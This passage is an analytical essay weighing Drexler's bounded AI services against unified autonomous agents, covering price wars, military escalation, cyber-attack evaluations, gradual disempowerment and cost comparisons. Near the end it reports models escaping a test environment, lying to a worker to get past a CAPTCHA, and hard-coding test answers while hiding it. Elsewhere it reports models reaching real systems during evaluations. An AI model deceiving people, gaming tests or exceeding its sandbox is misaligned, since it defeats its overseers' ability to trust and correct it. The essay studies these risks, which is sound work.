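The line between tactics and strategy is also less firm than section 27 implies, because many small tactical actions can commit a company to something nobody chose. Suppose the drug company and its rival both sell a blood test for liver scarring, and each has a pricing service that can undercut the other's latest price by 1 percent. If the services take turns and make one cut a minute, the price halves in 69 minutes, even though no director decided to start a price war.

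A limit on the total price change would prevent most of the damage. If the company's service has to stop and ask a director once the price has fallen by 20 percent, it stops after 23 minutes. The director might take three hours to answer, and the rival would win most of the new orders in that time. The company can bear that loss, so people can take back a strategic decision that fast services have begun to make. The limit has to apply to the total because no limit on a single cut would have stopped the price from falling.

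In a war, a delay of three hours can be too long. Suppose two countries have each authorized their defenses to answer any attack with one and a half times the force. The tenth reply is about 58 times as large as the first attack. The leaders on each side approved their own strategy in advance, as Drexler recommends, but nobody approved the combination. He may be right that surprises demanding an instant change of strategy are rare when one side plans carefully, but they could become more common when several sides have standing strategies that act quickly and are kept secret from one another.

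A reader of Drexler's work suggested that every government might learn from AI services that whoever attacked first was certain to win. Strategy would then be as urgent as missile defense. In section 29, Drexler proposes giving security systems far greater resources than any attacker for planning, gathering intelligence and acting. In section 31, he adds that even an ability that is enormous by present standards can fail to give anyone dominance if others have it too. Both replies depend on how power is distributed. The same reader imagined a secret advance in computer hardware that would let one country run services no other country could match.

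Having many decisions to make can weaken human control even when each one is slow. Gwern writes that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones as their use grew. He saw signs that operational pressure was turning human control into a formality. By 2019, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. Gwern expects law, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters to slow this trend, but not to remove the pressure behind it. Drexler's distinction does not cover this case well, because an officer with ten minutes for a decision may still approve it without thought if a hundred others are waiting.

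### Autonomy without an open-ended goal

In all of these examples, competition rewards the ability to act without waiting for a person. That does not mean it also rewards open-ended goals. A trading system can sell everything it holds when the market closes and start again the next morning. A ship's crew can authorize its missile defense system to act on its own for one watch and in one stretch of sea. Such systems are as fast as any agent with a lasting goal, because the limits do not slow them down while they operate.

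Ngo expected agents with open-ended goals to overtake services in a longer race because the agents would work harder at improving themselves. Services improve only as far as people tell them to, and people are cautious and slow. Shah agreed that this made AGI agents more likely to improve faster, but he doubted that the effect was large, because developers are not especially cautious about AI research they consider safe and could treat the development of basic components the same way.

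Ngo's argument is again mostly about autonomy. A developer who wanted to match the agent's pace could authorize a hundred improvement jobs in advance, with each starting once the previous one passed its tests. This would reduce safety by removing most of the human checks between jobs, but no system would need a goal that lasted beyond the hundredth job.

Lasting goals could also help in dealings that depend on trust. Suppose the company's purchasing agent and a supplier each choose every month whether to deal honestly. Honest dealing earns each side 3 points a month. A side that cheats an honest partner earns 5 points once, after which neither trusts the other and each earns 1 point a month. If the relationship continues from one month to the next with probability δ, honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

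3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2.

A purchasing agent that optimizes only for the current month would ignore the left-hand side and take the 5 points. An agent that optimizes over years of expected dealings with the supplier would be honest, and the supplier would have reason to trust it. But the company can get the same result by instructing each month's agent to keep the company's promises, or by including the supplier's goodwill in the agent's score. The long-term interest then belongs to the company, which continues to exist from month to month anyway. The supplier only has to believe that the company will probably renew the arrangement and keep the instruction.

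### A break-in overnight

The clearest current evidence of what an agent can do alone in a conflict comes from computer security. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute, which is part of the UK government, had given the network strong security controls and planted no way in. No model had completed an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. Constantin (2026) gives the time and cost in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

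| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If GPT-6.2 Astra began an attack when the staff went home at 6 p.m., it would succeed at about 9:24 the next morning at the median pace, or before midnight at the fastest. A company whose defenses could not act without a manager's approval would need a manager available all night.

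The test conditions favored the attacker. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real attack might take longer or fail, but the results are still strong evidence that an agent can carry out long, adversarial work without human help.

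The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) provides no evidence that the agent needs an open-ended goal. The task was to find and exploit a path through one network, so it had a definite end. The institute also did not compare one agent with a team of services. Attackers outside the laboratory also seem to want help with definite tasks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors are after, but highly likely to help them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. On this assessment, people still supply the goals and AI does more of the work.

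Rivals who delegate more to AI are already a problem in cybersecurity. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that defenders have more to lose from mistakes. An attacker who crashes somebody else's computer can try another, while a hospital that wrongly disconnects its own computers may harm patients. Chismon's warning counts against Drexler's hope that greater resources will give defenders the advantage, since resources help less if defenders are afraid to use them.

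At that time, nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks to match the growth in AI's abilities. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The agency found that the attackers' tools gave them no new abilities, but that they were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster, more persistently and at lower cost. Autonomy was therefore still valuable to them.

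An agent given a bounded task may not stay within it. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. A client who gives an agent autonomy for speed loses the chance to stop it before it exceeds the task, so its permissions have to limit it without human supervision.

### Losing influence when nobody seizes it

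*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition could take power away from people even if no AI system sought it. Economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, choose what to buy, and do the work these institutions need. Companies have to hire people and sell them things they want. In the United States, about 60 percent of economic output goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, people lose wages and much of their influence over what companies produce. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies that gain can use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which makes it harder for government to correct the economy.

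Each step follows from ordinary competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give AI substantial control, including over investment and resource allocation. They also expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over. This would especially undermine Drexler's plan for strategy, which relies on people choosing well among excellent options. That takes judgment, which most leaders acquire through years of more junior work. If nobody does that work, the next generation of directors may have little ability to judge the options they are authorized to choose among.

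Comprehensive services could cause all of this without any unified agent, so it is not a counterexample to Drexler's claim about value. In section 27, Drexler considers whether a leader would want to give up control. He leaves out the problem Kulveit and colleagues study, which is what happens when millions of people and companies each make a sensible choice to use more AI. The liver company's directors could keep all their formal powers, but if most patients had lost their incomes and the remaining customers were AI-run businesses, the directors could stay in business only by making something other than liver drugs.

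The argument depends on AI continuing to improve until it can replace people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. The argument also depends on human oversight putting some competitors at a disadvantage. Where the law imposes the same delay on everyone, no company gains by removing people. Drug companies already compete under such a rule, since none of them can sell a new drug until a regulator has reviewed its trials. Kulveit and colleagues would expect the companies with the most to gain from faster approval to use their growing wealth to weaken that rule.

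## What unification saves and who gains from it

Suppose services can do every job in the liver programme fast enough to keep up with the company's rival. A single system might still do the same work better or for less money, and its owner might profit from it even if other people lost.

### The same abilities in every job

Ngo points out in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that people use mostly the same mental abilities for most tasks. A scientist who reads a toxicity report, plans a budget and writes to the regulator relies on the same grasp of language and of other people's intentions each time. If many AI services also need the same abilities, building those abilities once should cost developers less than building them into every service. Ngo thought it would therefore probably be more efficient to combine the services in a single system.

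Shah also argued that a single agent would produce better results. In his summary of Drexler, he wrote that the lesson of deep learning seemed to be that end-to-end training works better than a structured approach wherever developers can use it. End-to-end training adjusts a whole system at once to improve its final result, while in a structured approach engineers build a part for each step and join the parts together. To recognize objects in photos, for example, engineers once wrote programs that found edges, grouped them into shapes and matched the shapes to known objects. Networks that learned their own steps from labeled photos later outperformed those programs. Shah saw the same change in language and the start of it in robotics, so he expected a single agent to outperform services at most tasks once someone could build one.

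Replying in section 17 of his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler accepts that end-to-end training is powerful for a particular task, including managing other systems, but asks what it would mean to train a system this way for every task at once. Driving and witty conversation have different inputs, outputs and measures of success. In 2017, researchers still found it hard to transfer skills even between similar video games. Drexler also thought that a separate component could learn its subject more thoroughly than a single task would require. For example, a system trained on mathematics could supply the mathematics that a system exploring theoretical physics might struggle to discover itself.

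Developers have answered his question with language models, since they can now train one network on many tasks, each with its own score. In a 2023 review of his report, Drexler wrote that language models significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument that a unified agent would be more complex than services. He also saw them as a sign that developers could reach general agents more directly than he had thought.

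He is still right that end-to-end training is compatible with services. Developers can train a coding agent end to end on thousands of programming jobs, and it remains a bounded service if each job ends.

### One base for many specialists

The critic who faulted Drexler's report for neglecting foundation models illustrated the savings with invented figures. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to train a model from scratch for each kind of work. Now suppose that a foundation model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each kind of work costs $1 billion. For n kinds of work, the totals in billions of dollars are

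separate models: 1,000n; shared base: 999 + n.

Automating the first kind of work costs $1 trillion with or without a shared base. Automating ten kinds costs $10 trillion with separate models but $1.009 trillion with a shared base. Companies using separate models would automate the most profitable work first and take decades to reach the rest. With a shared base, they could automate almost nothing until the base was ready, and almost everything soon afterwards. The critic added that this change need not be sudden, because each generation of models had been somewhat more general than the last.

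Specialized models are still useful because large general models cost more to run. A company that translates millions of documents would want to compress a general model until it could do little besides translate. But a chief executive's job draws on so many abilities that compressing a model for it might not be worthwhile. Drexler cited research from 2023 in which much smaller models trained for particular tasks outperformed large language models.

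The critic also expected only a few companies to supply foundation models, because training costs so much and customers would have little use for a model far behind the best. Most services would then be built on a handful of models and might share the same faults, although governments might find so few developers easier to control. Those developers would profit whether their customers used the models as services or as unified agents.

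### Sharing a model without sharing a goal

Separate services can run on the same model, so they can achieve the savings that Ngo and the critic describe. Drexler concluded in 2023 that general abilities make specialists easier to produce.

*Agenty AGI How Tempting* describes software as more like an agent when its goals cover many areas and reach far into the future. The essay also reports a reader's suggestion that intelligence and agency are independent, and that intelligence is the hard part. If so, a developer who has already developed the intelligence can use it in either a general agent or a set of services.

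Another reader imagined replacing the learning algorithm inside every service with a single ideal one, and suspected this would not make any service more of an agent. Someone who mostly agreed still expected people to build an agent with such an algorithm, because the agent could bring economic benefits that services had not provided. But Drexler disputes that those benefits exist, and a better algorithm would improve the services too.

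Giving one agent the goal for the whole programme also saves people from having to explain the purpose again at each handover. But, as Drexler argues in section 13, that goal has to motivate every useful task and no harmful ones. An agent whose goal is to get the liver drug approved has a reason to make the safety data look better than they are, unlike a service that developers score on how accurately it reports those data.

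### Training, coordination and checking

Suppose the drug company needs 1,000 jobs done this year, in ten roles. It can train a small specialist for each role, give one general model ten sets of instructions, or assign everything to a unified agent that runs on the same general model. All three options start from an existing foundation model, so the cost of building that model doesn't affect the choice. The prices in the table are invented, and the quality of the work is the same in every column.

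| Cost | Ten specialists | One model, ten services | Unified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training | $200,000 | – | – |
| Running the models | $50,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Coordination | $100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Checking by people | $75,000 | $75,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $425,000 | $375,000 | $410,000 |

Coordination costs money because at each handover one run writes instructions and another reads them, along with the relevant records. The unified agent only has to keep notes. Checking the agent costs more in this example, though, because it moves between jobs without delivering a separate result for each, so reviewers have to reconstruct what it did.

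Each specialist saves $150 a job in running costs, so the ten would repay their training after about 1,333 jobs. The company has too few jobs for that, and sharing a model saves it $50,000. Unifying the work saves another $90,000 in coordination but adds $125,000 in checking. When both arrangements use the same model, services are cheaper if

C(services) − C(agent) < V(agent) − V(services),

where C is the cost of coordination and V is the cost of checking. If the agent's work took no more checking than the services' work, the agent would cost $285,000 and be the cheapest of the three.

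Checking makes up more of the total cost as computing gets cheaper. If running and coordinating the models cost a tenth as much and people's time cost the same, the ten services on one model would cost $105,000 and the agent $221,000. Checking would make up 71 percent of the first bill and 90 percent of the second. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, describes a paper by researchers at MIT, Washington University and UCLA that extends this point to the whole economy. The paper argues that once machines can do most tasks, people's ability to control and benefit from them depends on how people use their limited capacity for monitoring and verification.

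Nobody has measured all these demands on time and computing for a real drug programme. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams of agents sometimes beat a single agent and sometimes did much worse. The experiments measured the computing that teams used to coordinate, but not the time people would need to check the results.

An agent that modifies itself would take still more work to check, because engineers would have to test it again after it changed. One reader of Drexler's 2023 review thought that a military would resort to such a system only if it were already losing a war against rogue AI.

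### What the owner gains

These comparisons assume that the client wants useful work. Another reader objected that someone might just want an agent that earns money in any way it can, with little or no supervision. Even if services could do everything the productive economy needs, the reader thought such an agent would be enormously valuable to its owner because the economy rewards rent-seeking, which means gaining wealth without creating any.

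Suppose an agent buys the whole month's supply of a laboratory reagent for $1 million, then sells it for $1.5 million to the laboratories that would otherwise have bought it for $1 million. After $20,000 in computing costs, the agent's owner gains $480,000, but the laboratories lose $500,000, so together they are $20,000 worse off. Agents can also make money in useful ways, such as finding cheaper suppliers, but the owner's profit alone doesn't show how the agent made it.

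Simpler programs already seek gains of this kind. Tech Policy Press' *The Rise and Fall and Rise Again of the First AI* describes swarms of bots on the social network X that found popular memes, publicized them and promoted new cryptocurrencies based on them. Buyers hoped to profit by buying before everyone else. The bots did a narrow, repetitive job, so even rent-seeking doesn't necessarily require a unified agent.

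The objection shows that private value and social value can differ widely. But a series of monthly trading jobs could earn nearly as much as an open-ended agent, so the agent mainly saves its owner the work of supervision.

Suppose a monthly review of the agent's methods costs the owner $1,000 and removes a 1 percent risk of a market disruption that would cost the owner $50,000 and everyone else $5 million. Skipping the review saves the owner $1,000 and adds only $500 in expected losses, so the owner is $500 better off on average. Everyone else combined is $50,000 worse off on average. Wei Dai has suggested that someone might build an agent to seize power before others could defend themselves. This is the extreme case, since the owner would gain power by taking it from everyone else.

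Developers have their own reasons to build general agents. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that companies hope to capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human labor. Services could also replace workers, so this is a reason to build capable AI of either kind. But a unified agent may be easier to sell, because the developer doesn't have to design a separate product for every trade. Personal agents such as Dots and Muse suggest demand for a single assistant, though much of their work consists of bounded jobs.

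Curiosity and prestige can also lead people to build agents that nobody needs. Drexler acknowledged the pull of curiosity in 2019, and in 2023 he named bragging rights among the motives that he thought could not justify the risk. Ngo suggested that researchers may prefer to build a goal-directed agent even if another approach works equally well, because people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals. Only one company can be first, so much of the prestige it gains is lost by its competitors.

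### Most of the benefits without the agents

Aguirre thinks people can get nearly all the benefits they want from AI without these risks. He defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants governments to prohibit systems that have all three at or above the highest human level. He would still allow what he calls Tool AI, such as AlphaGo, which was highly capable but narrow, or a small language model, which is general but neither very capable nor autonomous.

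Aguirre thinks such tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". He notes that training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as training GPT-4. He also thinks medicine would advance quickly if biologists and chemists had better tools, since the world already has millions of talented people to use them. For broader work, he would combine tools into larger systems that people can monitor, citing Drexler's model as an example. No single part would be close to AGI, and people would keep strict control of the whole.

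Aguirre concedes that such combinations might take more engineering effort than one large network. He would make them more competitive by limiting computing power, starting with caps of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations on the total computation behind a model's output and 10²⁰ operations a second while it runs. His concession weakens Drexler's claim about private value. If developers need a legal limit to make the modular design practical, some would save money by ignoring it. The limit therefore has to be justified by the harm it prevents to other people.

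Aguirre would also make the developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems liable for any harm, without requiring victims to prove that the developers were at fault. In the trading example, anyone who had to pay the full $5 million for a disruption would spend $1,000 on the review. But liability works poorly when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale disasters and proposes licensing and safety standards instead.

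Aguirre's restrictions go further than Drexler's. He would prohibit even a bounded agent if its autonomy, generality and intelligence all reached the highest human level. His claim about benefits is therefore harder to defend, especially now that agents can complete some tasks that would take a person a week. He gives good examples of what tools can do, but he doesn't compare tools with autonomous agents on the same work, so it is unclear how much people would give up.

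In 2025, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more limited system called Scientist AI. It would develop theories to explain data and would answer questions with probabilities, but it would not act in the world or pursue its own goals. That makes it more like Karnofsky's tools than Drexler's services. It could estimate how likely a protein is to cause liver scarring, but the company would need people or other systems to order the samples and run the tests.

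### Does effective training produce agents anyway?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that developers can make AI highly effective while keeping it a tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven and agent-like as developers train them to be more effective. Wanting a docile tool isn't enough to prevent this, because training rewards whatever works, including cheating that goes unnoticed.

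Yudkowsky and Soares give examples from several models. OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. GPT-4 told a worker it had a vision impairment so the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep programs out of a website. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that returned the answers a test expected instead of solving the problem, and users reported that it hid the cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI companies are building agents on purpose, because users want them and investors are excited about them.

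Drexler expects strong training to have nearly the opposite effect. In Shah's analogy, engineers optimize a racecar for speed and a bus for carrying passengers, and neither becomes a vehicle that does everything. Similarly, if developers optimize a service hard for one task, any long-term planning that doesn't help with the task should disappear. This is reasonable to expect of a small specialized model, but it is less reassuring for a general model trained on thousands of different tasks, because habits that help with many of them can survive.

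Ngo gave another reason to expect agents. Humans are the only known general intelligence, and they became intelligent by acting fairly freely in the world, so AI might have to learn the same way. Drexler replied in 2023 that language models had learned a great deal about the world without acting in it. His reply answers the claim that broad knowledge requires action, but it no longer describes how the best models learn, because developers have since relied heavily on training in which models do act.

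*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, uses chess programs to show that a system can pursue a goal hard within narrow limits. These programs play far better than any person, yet they consider only legal moves. They never hack the computer or distract their opponent, even if that would help them win. The example is a good argument for strict permissions, but it is less informative about training, because a chess program's designers choose every action open to it, while o1 could use a computer in ways nobody had listed.

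The same reply addresses an argument from decision theory. Suppose an agent would pay $1 for each of three exchanges: A for B, B for C, and C for A. A trader could take $3 from it and leave it with what it had at the start. Some people infer that an agent must have consistent preferences about every possible state of the world to avoid such losses. But it could instead remember its past trades and refuse any that would complete a losing series. It would then turn down the exchange of C for A without needing preferences about the rest of the world.

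Soares has also objected to Drexler's model directly, for much the same reasons as Ngo. He expects that either the services will lack the most important part of intelligence, or one of them will be as hard to align as an AGI agent. Such a service would be less safe, but it could do the difficult work, as Drexler's claim about value requires.

The incidents that Yudkowsky and Soares describe all happened while a model worked on an assigned task. These incidents are evidence that effective systems may use methods nobody approved, whether or not the systems have goals that last beyond the task. For the drug company, this would raise the cost of checking both the services and the unified agent.
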